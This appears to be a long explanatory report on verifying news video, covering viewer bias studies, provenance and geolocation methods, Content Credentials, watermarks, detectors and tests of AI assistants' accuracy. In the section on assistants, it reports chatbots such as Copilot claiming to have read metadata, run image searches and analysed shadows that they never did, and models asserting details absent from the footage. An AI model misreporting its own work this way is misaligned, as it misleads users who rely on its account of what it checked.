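Two of the experiments suggest a reason. Actors deliberately did simple things such as kicking over a bin or dropping a magazine. In one of these experiments, viewers rated the actor's intent at an average of 6.40 when they saw the whole body, 6.46 when a body camera showed the arms or feet, and 4.97 when it showed no part of the actor. People seem to attribute less intent to someone they can't see. The actors had rehearsed these acts, so the lower ratings were less accurate.

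The last experiment, with 203 adults eligible for jury service in Illinois, is harder to interpret. All of them read a police report about an officer who knocked on the window of a stopped car and startled the driver, who accelerated and crashed. Some then watched footage of the incident. Of those who saw body-camera footage, 49% would have indicted the officer for assault, compared with 71% of those who saw dashboard footage and 73% of those who only read the report. Yet those who only read the report gave the lowest ratings of intent. Turner and colleagues had not expected this and could not fully explain it. The camera angle clearly affected decisions, but only partly by changing how people judged the officer's intent.

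All the videos in these experiments were silent. Sound could weaken the effect, since a body camera may record the wearer's voice even when it doesn't show the wearer.

### What an assistant should conclude

People's identities shape what they report seeing, so the feeling that a video is obvious is weak evidence about what it shows. An assistant shouldn't accept an account just because someone says that anyone can see it.

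The first step holds within limits. The protest experiment is the best evidence for it because the researchers changed only the supposed cause. The car-chase survey shows that the effect can be modest and varies by question.

The second step depends on who is speaking. A statement is evidence for a claim only if people are more likely to make it when the claim is true. Suppose a party's supporters would say a video clearly supports their side 90% of the time when it does and 80% of the time when it doesn't. If you thought the claim was 50% likely, hearing them say so should raise your estimate only to about 53%. If their opponents would concede the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, their concession should raise your estimate from 50% to about 82%. These figures are invented, but they show why agreement across political lines deserves far more weight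 than confidence on one side.

Some accounts of a video are still better than others. In the protest experiment, the demonstrators stood in the same places in both versions, so a viewer who would have seen blocking under one label but not the other would have been wrong in one of the two cases. If nobody could be right or wrong about the footage, the researchers could not call the difference a bias. Likewise, if one person counts four fouls and another counts ten, at least one of them has miscounted or misapplied the rules, and a referee with the film could work out which.

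Bias also affects some methods more than others. Viewers' politics may change how frightening they find Harris's driving, but will hardly change their count of the red lights he ran if they stop the video to count. Other cameras, measurements and records can check an account in ways that having the same partisans rewatch the video cannot.

Kahan and colleagues suggest that before declaring a fact beyond dispute, a judge should try to picture the people who would dispute it, and think again if they belong to a recognisable social group. This is a useful habit, but it is mainly meant to keep the law legitimate in the eyes of different communities, and Kahan and colleagues say that accuracy at a reasonable cost is not the point of having juries. Someone who asks an assistant what a clip shows mostly wants accuracy. An assistant that can predict disagreement should therefore check the evidence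 again, but it shouldn't withhold a conclusion that survives the check just because some people will dispute it.

### Whether a model inherits these effects

All these experiments tested people, so they can't establish how a vision-language model behaves. A model has no side to support, but it learns to describe pictures largely from text that people wrote. If those writers used "blocking" more readily for protesters they disliked, the model could learn to apply the word more readily to the same protesters. If a government controlled which descriptions went into the training data, the bias could even be deliberate.

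Captions are a more immediate risk. A model given a clip and a post about it is in much the same position as the viewers of the protest video. The post may correctly identify the place, but it may also affect how the model describes an ambiguous shove. One check is to describe the footage before reading the caption, then see whether the description changes afterward.

Slow motion could mislead a model about how long an action took, because the timestamps follow the slowed clip. At quarter speed, a half-second movement that could have fallen between two sampled frames lasts two seconds and appears in two of them, so the model gets more visual information about it. But if the model doesn't detect the change of speed, it could report that a man had two seconds to think when he had half a second.

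## Checking where a video comes from

A caption can change what people report seeing in a video, so investigators try to establish the video's *provenance* without relying on the caption. Provenance means who recorded the video, when and where, and what anyone has done to the file since. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* describes many of the investigators' methods. It is a guide from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, to collecting online material that courts can use. The guide divides verification into checks on the source, the file and the content, and the results should agree.

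Deepfakes, recordings that AI has generated or altered to look real, are less common than other kinds of visual disinformation, as Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler note in *Beyond Credibility*, but they get most of the attention. One of the other kinds is miscaptioned footage, and the quickest way to expose it is usually to find an older copy.

### Finding the earliest copy

An investigator first picks *keyframes*, stills that each represent a different scene, and runs them through a reverse image search, which looks for matching pictures online. A frame with an unusual building works better than one full of smoke. The investigator also searches for place names, slogans shouted in the clip, and phrases from the caption in the local language. Some tools speed this up. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes one that extracts keyframes from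 videos and compares images with a database of fakes that fact-checkers have debunked.

If an identical copy of a clip was online before the event, the clip can't show the event. First Draft's *Verifying Online Information* (2019) includes this test in its rubric for photos. A search that finds no older copy is much weaker evidence, because an older copy may be cropped, mirrored or missing from the search engine's index. Bellingcat's *Advanced Guide on Verifying Video Content* (2017) calls reverse image search "flawed, but still useful" and warns that some videos may be nearly impossible to verify without the original file.

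Even the oldest copy found online may not be the original. OHCHR advises investigators to write "first copy found online" instead of "first copy online", since the uploader may have deleted the original, or people may have shared the clip in private messages first. An assistant should word its answer the same way.

Platforms often remove graphic footage, so investigators save what they find. OHCHR's minimum for court use is to save the page's web address, its source code and a dated capture of the whole page. It also recommends recording a *hash*, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so a matching hash shows that nobody has altered the saved copy. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) points out that a matching hash can't show that the file was authentic when the investigator saved it.

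An assistant with web search can already run text searches, including in languages the user can't read. *REVERSE* (2026) describes an experimental agent that combines text search with reverse image searches on parts of a picture, so whether an assistant can also search by image depends mainly on whether the company connects it to such a tool.

### Matching the place

To find where someone filmed a clip, investigators list its fixed features, such as rooflines, road markings and shop signs, and look for the same arrangement on maps, satellite images and street-level photographs. Several features in the right positions can establish the place almost beyond doubt, but a single feature can easily mislead. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, which republishes an August 2025 trial by Bellingcat, includes a photo of a hotel and a Ferris wheel at Noordwijk, on the Dutch coast. Many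 of the older models chose Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, although the wheel there stands on a pier and the one in the photo stands behind dunes. Matching can also fail when construction or bombing has changed a street since the reference pictures were taken.

Models have become good at guessing which region an image shows. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on Google Street View scenes in which they could turn, zoom and move. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best model on 42 rounds from the world championship of GeoGuessr, a location-guessing game. Its average score was equivalent to an error of 207 kilometres, compared with 70 kilometres for the better of the two finalists in each round. The players had one minute and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps but no map or web search.

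An assistant that can open maps might do better than this. Users can't move around inside a phone video to see more of the scene, though Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score when the researchers cut each view to its top or bottom half. Disputes over shootings and air strikes often depend on a particular street corner, so an error of 207 kilometres is far too large. The assistant should therefore treat its guess as a lead and confirm it by comparing the clip with pictures of the exact spot. It should also give the user the coordinates so that they can repeat the comparison.

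### Fixing the time

Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) explains how to work out the sun's position from a shadow. The shadow's direction gives the sun's compass bearing, and its length relative to the object gives the sun's angle above the horizon. The tangent of that angle equals the object's height divided by the shadow's length, so if a man 1.8 metres tall casts a 1.8-metre shadow on level ground, the sun is 45 degrees up. SunCalc, a free online tool, shows when the sun reaches that position at a given place and date.

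A small error in measuring a shadow can noticeably change the estimated time. If the sun is at 45 degrees and someone measures the shadow as 10% too long, they will calculate an angle of about 42 degrees. When the sun is climbing 10 degrees an hour, that moves the estimate by about 16 minutes. Shadows are also poor evidence of the date, because the sun follows almost the same path on neighbouring days and on a matching date on the other side of the solstice. Investigators therefore usually get the date from other evidence and use shadows to find the hour. Bellingcat's *Shadow Finder* takes a date and time and shows where on Earth a shadow could have fallen. Bellingcat recommends it for ruling places out, and warns that the time of a post is often not the time of recording.

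Weather records are also better for ruling out dates than for confirming them. A dry street is strong evidence that a video wasn't filmed on an afternoon of heavy rain, but sunshine fits too many days to confirm a date. A clock in the picture can narrow the time to a minute if it is right, and investigators can check it against something else in the clip whose time they know.

An assistant can calculate the sun's position and look up the weather, but measuring a shadow that runs toward the camera is harder. Models can also estimate the year from clothes, cars and image quality. *GTPred* (Li, Chen and Wang, 2026) tested 15 models on 370 photographs from a period of more than 120 years, with partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.88 for the year and Grok-4.1 scored 0.61. Estimating the year could expose a clip from ten years ago, but it would not distinguish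 last night from the night before. The tests by Mao and colleagues and by Li and colleagues used still images, so they don't establish how well models locate or date video.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes a 2025 test in which models that got a photo's location wrong often went on to get the date and photographer wrong too. An assistant can reduce this risk by looking for evidence of the date that doesn't depend on its guess about the location.

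### Lining up recordings and finding cuts

When several people film an event, investigators can put the recordings on one timeline using a moment they all captured, such as a flash, a slamming door or a shot. The combined timeline may show an order of events that no single camera recorded. Independent recordings from different angles are also strong evidence of authenticity, since a forger would have to match every movement across all of them. Reposts of the same recording add no further evidence, even if they come from different accounts.

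Aligning videos by sound can introduce errors because sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so a phone 170 metres from a gun records the shot half a second late. The shots that killed Renee Good were so close together that aligning a distant recording by sound alone could match a shot to the wrong movement. Aligning the videos by an event visible in both avoids this delay and, at 30 frames a second, can be accurate to within about a thirtieth of a second.

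Aligned recordings also expose cuts. If someone has removed ten seconds from one clip, everything after the cut appears ten seconds earlier than in the others. With only one recording, investigators look for sudden jumps in people's positions, the shadows or the background noise. Trimming the beginning leaves no such jump, so it is worth searching for a longer copy. OHCHR says an incomplete clip can still be useful evidence, but the gaps may reduce its weight.

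An assistant that samples one frame per second can't do this work precisely. One that can run code on the uploaded files could compare the soundtracks directly and check every frame for jumps. But most users have only a link or a compressed copy of one clip.

### Identifying the uploader

The person who posted a clip may not have filmed it, so investigators look for whoever did and ask for the original file and anything recorded just before and after. OHCHR recommends reading the account's earlier posts to see whether the person seems to have been in the right country, and checking for ties to the groups involved. Such ties are a reason to check more carefully, but they do not show that the footage is false, because partisans can post genuine videos.

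An assistant can read public posts, but it usually can't phone a witness or judge how they answer questions. Models also did worst at identifying the photographer in Columbia Journalism Review's test. OHCHR says that investigators can often authenticate a recording without knowing who made it, and it warns about risks to sources and witnesses. An assistant therefore has little reason to name a private person who filmed the police.

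### A Kentucky gun range presented as Syria

On 13 October 2019, a few days after Turkey attacked Kurdish forces in northern Syria, ABC News broadcast night footage of gunfire and explosions, presenting it as a Turkish attack on the border town of Tal Abyad. Viewers and reporters matched the clip to a 2017 YouTube video of a night shoot at the Knob Creek Gun Range in Kentucky. ABC withdrew the clip and apologised on 14 October.

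An investigator repeating the check would start with an image search on keyframes of the largest explosions, since frames of scattered gunfire at night look much alike. A text search for "Tal Abyad" would mostly find other copies with the same false caption. The YouTube title included the name of the gun range but not Syria or Turkey, so an image search, or someone who recognised the event, would be more useful than a text search.

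The next step is to play the two videos side by side. They match only if the same explosions occur in the same order, at the same intervals and in the same parts of the frame, which two separate events would almost never produce. YouTube records the upload date itself, and a video uploaded in 2017 can't show an attack in 2019. If the videos match, the caption is false, even if nobody has yet confirmed where the recording was made.

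The Kentucky location needs further evidence, because a video's title is only the uploader's description. An investigator can't use shadows at night, but can compare the terrain and the crowd with other visitors' videos of the range. An assistant with picture search could do most of this if it compared the two videos rather than relying on a similar thumbnail.

The match does not show who gave ABC the clip, or whether that person knew it was not footage of the Turkish offensive. It also does not cast doubt on the offensive itself, which many other sources documented. An assistant that answered only "this video is fake" would be wrong, because the recording was genuine, and could leave the user thinking that the offensive never happened.

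### Content Credentials

Software that looked only for AI would have missed the deception in the ABC clip, because the footage came from a real camera. Technical provenance is an attempt to attach a reliable history to a video file. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, according to Wikipedia's *Content Credentials*.

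In the system C2PA (2025) describes, a camera or editing program writes a record of what happened to the file, such as when and where someone made it, which edits they made and whether they used AI. The program adds a hash of the pictures and sound, then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key could have produced it. A certificate that follows an existing standard, X.509, identifies the key's owner. To check the file later, a program computes the hash again, compares it with the one in the record, and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.

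If everything matches, the file has not changed since the named signer signed it. This is strong evidence of the file's history, but C2PA says that credentials do not establish whether the recorded information is true. A camera could correctly sign footage of actors, or of a screen playing a deepfake. Someone can also put a false caption on a signed clip, although a signed time and place might show that the caption is false. When an editor adds signed clips to a compilation, the editing program can record that it checked each clip's credential, but a viewer usually can't repeat that check without the original clips.

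Uploading a video often destroys its credential. Platforms convert videos into smaller files and may drop the attached record. Even if they keep it, the converted video no longer matches the hash. C2PA's remedy is an invisible watermark, or a stored *fingerprint* computed from the pictures, that lets a program find a copy of the record online. This only works if whoever made or published the file set it up.

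C2PA says "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, but explains that nobody should draw a conclusion from the lack of a credential alone. That is still the right approach to eyewitness video in late 2026. Although the standard had reached version 2.4 by April, Dashti warned courts in November not to reject footage from conflict zones just because witnesses filmed it on ordinary devices without credentials.

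### Watermarks and detectors

An AI watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive after a platform has removed the attached record. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system. Such systems generally use two neural networks. One makes changes across the finished image that are too small for people to notice. The other learns to recognise those changes, even after cropping or compression, and reports whether the signal is strong enough to count as a watermark.

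By October 2025 Google had put its SynthID watermark on more than ten billion images and video frames. That figure covers only Google's own output, so it does not indicate how much of the AI video in circulation carries a watermark. Trusted testers could use Google's checking service by then, and in December 2025 Google let users of the Gemini app upload short videos and ask whether Google's AI had made them.

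A valid watermark shows that someone used an AI generator, but not how much of the clip AI made, since the person may have changed only part of a real recording. A missing SynthID watermark shows almost nothing, because the clip may be genuine, another company's model may have made it, or someone may have removed the watermark. When Gemini finds no SynthID watermark, it should say that it found no sign of Google's AI and should not call the video real.

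Visible signs that a video is AI-generated are less reliable than a valid watermark. In January 2026, DW checked fake videos of immigration agents circulating alongside the real footage from Minneapolis. One showed a New York subway station with a garbled name, and another carried the logo of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. But anyone can crop out a logo or paste one onto a genuine clip, and DW notes that older signs such as unnatural blinking have become rarer.

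Forensic detectors don't need a watermark. Developers train them on real and generated examples to distinguish the two by their statistical differences. A detector then scores how closely a new file resembles the generated examples, which can only support an estimate of how likely the file is to be generated. Dashti notes that detectors may miss new methods of manipulation and may flag genuine footage that someone has compressed, resized or converted. Nearly every viral clip has been changed in at least one of these ways, so a detector's published accuracy may not apply to a clip from X. An assistant should weigh the score alongside other evidence.

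### The liar's dividend

Because people know that AI can fabricate video, someone caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake and encourage viewers to reject it. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the *liar's dividend*.

The evidence that politicians benefit from falsely calling real reports misinformation is stronger for text than for video. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes five experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals. Some then read a made-up reply in which the politician falsely called the report misinformation. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read a text report and no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false denial. For video, only one of four comparisons showed a benefit,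 in an experiment just after the 2022 US elections in which the politician blamed opponents for the supposed deepfake.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find an effect for video. In early 2024, 182 people in Germany, most of them students, each watched a real clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words. Half then read an apology from the politician, and the other half read a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

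| Politician and reply | Leadership ability | Belief that the video was manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Dade Phelan, deepfake claim | 4.39 | 5.21 |
| Dade Phelan, apology | 2.97 | 4.09 |
| Robin Comey, deepfake claim | 4.07 | 4.12 |
| Robin Comey, apology | 3.01 | 3.32 |

The lie clearly worked better than the apology. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, though, because Schiff and colleagues compared false denials of video with silence, whereas an apology confirms the scandal. Some of the gap may exist because apologising hurt the politician's ratings. In the German team's analysis, only about a sixth of the lie's advantage in leadership ratings came through the belief that the video was fake. A rating of 4 meant "undecided", so even after reading Phelan's apology, viewers were on average unsure whether the clip was genuine.

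These experiments predate the latest video generators, which may have made such denials more believable. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeing Is Not Believing* that realistic AI videos reduce people's confidence in authentic ones.

People also doubt recordings for reasons unrelated to technology. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines comments on a fabricated recording of Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, apparently ordering an attack on civilians. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned the use of AI. Many people rejected the recording because it conflicted with their politics. They were right in this case, but the same reasoning would lead them to reject a genuine recording. The recording was audio rather than video, and commenters may not have given all their reasons.

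Dashti proposes a rule for the International Criminal Court that an assistant could adapt. The side offering a recording first gives basic evidence of its origin. An opponent who wants closer scrutiny must give a reason specific to that recording, such as an impossible shadow or a conflict with other footage, but does not have to prove it is fake. The judges then decide how much further checking the objection justifies. Saying "it could be AI" is not enough, because anyone could say that about any video. The threshold has to stay low, since the person objecting may have no access to the original file and no money for an expert.

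## How accurate AI assistants have been

AI assistants have accepted fake clips as real, dismissed genuine recordings as fake, placed real footage at the wrong event and reported details that no camera captured. They do worst on new footage that nobody has checked yet, and much better on text claims that fact-checkers have already examined. A good score on text claims is therefore weak evidence that an assistant can judge a new video.

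### Full Fact's trial

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors by AI models in the first five months of testing that began in February 2026. Its reporters wrote neutral questions that a reader might ask about claims they were checking. Just before publishing each article, they put the question to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Google's Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). They asked again after publication to see whether the answers had improved.

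Of the 39 entries on Full Fact's list, 33 date from before publication, and some cover the same question going wrong in several models. They fall into these types:

| Type of error | Entries | Of which video |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or fictional material accepted as real | 16 | 7 |
| Genuine footage or photo given the wrong event, place or date | 10 | 9 |
| Genuine footage dismissed as AI-generated | 1 | 1 |
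| False statements about documents, people or policies | 6 | 0 |

The total number of questions isn't stated, so these counts can't be converted into an error rate. The single dismissal of genuine footage doesn't show that this mistake is rare, because fact-checkers mostly pick claims they suspect are false, which gives a model few chances to reject a true one. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 entries and the next model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 11. This suggests Grok did worst, if all the models got the same questions.

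Publishing a fact-check helped, but not reliably. Every model that had accepted a fake photo from a Ryanair flight judged it correctly after the fact-check. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used ChatGPT through an API, a connection for software developers, which does not reproduce what ordinary users get. It also objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the image or video files. The second objection is fair about what the errors show, because a model that received only the caption can't have misread the picture. But its answer would still mislead a user who pasted in the same link.

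Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. But Google tried them after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact-checks were probably already online, so its test can't show how the website would have answered on the first day. X did not respond.

### Fakes accepted as real

A test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, avoids the problem with links because its researchers uploaded the video files. For the test, reported in *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) made 20 videos of false claims with OpenAI's Sora and removed its visible logo with a free tool. They then asked three chatbots "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video. Grok failed in 95% of the 40 tests, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. With the logo left in place, the failure rate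 fell to 30% for Grok, 7.5% for ChatGPT and zero for Gemini, so the chatbots depended heavily on the logo.

One of the videos appeared to show an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old. ChatGPT and Gemini both responded that news sources confirmed the incident or were consistent with it. OpenAI acknowledged to NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, but its responses mentioned this in only 2.5% of tests.

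The failure rates count refusals to answer as failures, so they slightly overstate how often the chatbots called a fake video real. All the videos were fake, so a chatbot that called everything AI-generated would have scored perfectly. Results also depend on which tools and fakes are tested. The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots, and many of these tools could spot basic fakes.

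Repeating a question can also change the answer. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Tel Aviv's, drew 6.8 million views on X. DFRLab collected 312 of Grok's replies to questions about it. Before X added a Community Note to the post, 31% of the replies wrongly accepted the video as showing damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. Someone who asked only once could not tell from the reply how much the others varied.

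Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, tested a harder task, in which a model had to search the web for related videos and explain what someone had falsified. Professional editors and AI tools produced 222 altered videos, each with three to five false points to find. The best of nine models, GPT-5.5, found 61% of the points, but found every point in only 43% of the videos. Its results varied enormously with the type of alteration:

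| Alteration | False points found | Videos fully explained |
|---|---|---|
| Face swapped for another person's | 11% | 4% |
| AI-generated segment inserted | 17% | 8% |
| Object added, removed or replaced | 14% | 4% |
| Events put in a different order to reverse cause and effect | 55% | 36% |
| Important part cut out | 73% | 60% |
| Real event spliced into a false context | 88% | 84% |

Searching helped most when an editor had cut or combined existing footage, because the original showed what was missing. It helped little with AI alterations, where models often detected the extra material but misidentified it as footage from another real video.

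The scores are low partly because Yu and colleagues kept only alterations that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed to spot by looking. Three researchers with editing experience, who could also search, fully explained only 37% of a sample of 54 videos. The topics included sport, product reviews and dashcam recordings rather than political disputes. The figures describe the first half of 2026 and may understate what the best assistants can do now, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since the test.

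### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

Dismissing a real video as fake can be as serious an error as accepting a fake one. On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah, and videos of the shooting spread on X. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* reports that Grok told users that effects made Kirk look as if he had been shot and that he was "fine and active as ever". Another reply said that news outlets and President Trump had confirmed his death, but still called the video a meme. By the next morning Grok acknowledged that Kirk was dead but still referred to an "unrelated" meme video.

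Grok made similar mistakes after the attack on a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney that December, which killed 15 people. Video showed a bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestling a gun from one of the attackers. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports that Grok described the verified clip as an old video of a man climbing a palm tree and suggested that it might be staged. Grok also labelled a genuine photo of a bloodied survivor as fake or staged, and users shared that answer to support a false claim that the survivor was an actor.

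These cases show that the error happens but not how often, because reporters pick out striking failures. Tests with genuine material give a better idea. In Columbia Journalism Review's 2025 test, researchers gave seven chatbots ten real news photos, and every chatbot called at least one of them AI-generated. The worst, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, did this with six. Some chatbots gave different verdicts on a downloaded photo and a screenshot of it.

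Newer models did better with video. Yu and colleagues also ran their search system on 60 authentic videos, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrongly flagged 5% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 16.7%, often because it misclassified ordinary cuts as manipulation. A developer who wants an assistant to catch more fakes also has to track how often it flags authentic videos, because a model that flags videos more readily will usually reject more real footage.

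### Real footage placed at the wrong event

On 8 March 2026 a fire destroyed a building beside Glasgow Central Station. Someone posted a clip of it on X with a caption about "firefighting efforts" in Tel Aviv, which Iran was attacking at the time. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok repeated the caption as fact and told another user that a real photo of the Glasgow fire was AI-generated. Full Fact identified the clip by matching it to a video the BBC had also used.

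In Full Fact's longer trial, ChatGPT also placed the Glasgow footage in Tel Aviv. It named the street and said the clip matched one that an Israeli broadcaster had posted on 26 October 2024. Both the date and the address were wrong, though such exact details would reassure most readers. Four models said footage of a London march in September 2025 showed a march by the same movement in May 2026. Two marches in one city share so many landmarks and flags that recognising the place does little to establish the date.

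The models have trouble finding an exact match partly because of how they search. Columbia Journalism Review explains that most of the chatbots it tested described the photo in words and then searched for those words. One of them confused a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco with a shelled kitchen in Ukraine, since "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both. The chatbots gave the correct place, date and photographer in only 14 of 280 answers. Requiring the photographer's name makes this a strict test, since someone asking about a protest clip usually doesn't need it.

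### Details that were never in the recording

DFRLab compared Grok's replies about the fake airport and found that Grok had said the video contained the words "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport". The only text in it was "Tel Aviv", in Arabic. Grok also told NewsGuard's researchers that a clip with the Sora logo came from "Sora News", which does not exist.

Chatbots can also claim to have done checks they didn't do. When Columbia Journalism Review's researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot about a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar, it said it had read the file's metadata, run three image searches and analysed the shadows. The screenshot they uploaded had no such metadata. Copilot concluded that a John Smith had taken the photo at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. Because a list of methods is no evidence that the chatbot used them, it is more useful to ask for links and coordinates that users can check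 themselves.

Asking an AI tool to "enhance" a blurred frame can lead it to invent details. If a face takes up 20 by 20 pixels and the user wants it at 400 by 400, the tool has to produce 160,000 pixels from 400. Many different faces would shrink to the same 400 pixels, so the frame can't determine which one is correct. The tool generates a plausible face based on patterns in its training images. A mask makes this worse because the frame then records almost nothing about the mouth and chin.

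After Jonathan Ross shot Renee Good, people used AI to "unmask" him from stills of the videos. The tools produced clear faces that were guesses, and strangers online accused men who had nothing to do with the shooting. Later that month, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. An AI-sharpened still made the object in his hand look like a gun, although the videos show him holding a phone. Pretti did have a handgun at his waist, so whether he had drawn it was central to the dispute, and the sharpened still falsely suggested that he had.

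Some kinds of processing are safer, such as brightening a frame or enlarging it by simple interpolation, which adds no new objects. Software can also recover some real detail by combining several frames of the same thing. An assistant can offer these methods, but it should not present a generated face or object as something the camera recorded.

### Text claims and ready-made evidence

Assistants look better on text claims, especially when compared with people. In Renault and colleagues' study of requests on X, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 57.9% of the time. Wack and Warren report that the three fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time when rating each post as true, false or uncertain. With only 188 posts, chance could easily explain the 1.4-point gap.

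An earlier version of *@Grok Is This True?*, based on 100 posts, reported less favourable results. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The versions of Grok that the researchers tested through the API did better than the public bot and about as well as the fact-checkers. API tests can therefore overstate the accuracy of a public assistant as well as understate it, which weakens the assumption behind OpenAI's and Google's complaints.

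Neither version gives separate results for video. The low agreement among professionals suggests that many of the posts had no clear answer, in which case no assistant could have matched all three. Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both rated. Asking a second assistant is therefore an easy way to find out that at least one answer is wrong, although two assistants that agree may have relied on the same bad source.

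DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 text claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models had to pick PolitiFact's rating from six options, ranging from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored them by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each rating equal weight, so a model gains little by always choosing the most common one. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that models relying on their own knowledge scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Extra reasoning added only 0.06 on average, and web search helped some models much more than others.

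The researchers then retrieved relevant summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave them to the models with each claim. The best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. This shows that models can use good evidence, but the evidence here came from the same articles that explained the correct ratings. No such article exists in the first hours after a shooting. The Stanford centre warns that performance on breaking news could be worse.

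NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. In mid-July, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran to six popular chatbots with web access. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed that the story was true. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots corrected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the stories. They left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did, though the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than either.

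NPR counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the falsehood at the beginning, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. One Meta AI answer, for example, did not count because it repeated an invented report about Ukrainian soldiers in France and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph. But the questions were text, and some of the stories dated back to December, so reliable reporting had often had time to accumulate. The test shows that current chatbots can resist false political stories, but it does not show how they would handle an unexplained clip from the previous night.

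### Why assistants get footage wrong

The lack of early reporting explains much of the difference. In the airport case, Grok began citing the Community Note within about a minute of the note's earliest known appearance, and used it 67 times to say that the video was inauthentic. Grok could rely on other people's checking without understanding the pictures any better. A working paper described by NPR found more generally that AI tools gave more inaccurate information when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Wars can produce a great deal of manipulated material, and ASL19 judges in *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) that its volume and reach were far greater in the 2026 war with Iran than in earlier conflicts.

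An assistant can also draw a wrong conclusion from accurate reporting. DFRLab found that Grok had identified an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv as authentic, based on stories from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those stories covered the real conflict but did not establish that the video came from it.

A caption makes this mistake more likely. If the caption is "Tel Aviv", an assistant that searches for fires in Tel Aviv during a missile attack will find plenty, and can mistake them for confirmation. Yu and colleagues saw models base their explanations on video titles and on-screen slogans rather than on the changes to the footage. As with the Kentucky gun-range clip, searching for what is in the picture works better than searching for the place in the caption. The assistant should then check whether each source discusses the clip itself or only the event the clip supposedly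 shows.

Failed searches cause the opposite error, in which an assistant calls a real image fake. GPT-5 told Columbia Journalism Review's researchers that a Reuters photo of destruction in Gaza was AI-generated, citing a "thorough reverse search" that had not found it in reputable outlets. But in Yu and colleagues' test, even the best text-based search found the source video only 60% of the time. Google Lens, a reverse image search tool, found it 26% of the time using 16 frames from each video.

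Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that a clip is fake, and its search would miss 40% of genuine clips and every fake one. A failed search should raise its estimate to only about 22%. On the first day, when few copies of a genuine clip are online, the search would miss more genuine clips, so a failed search should raise the estimate even less.

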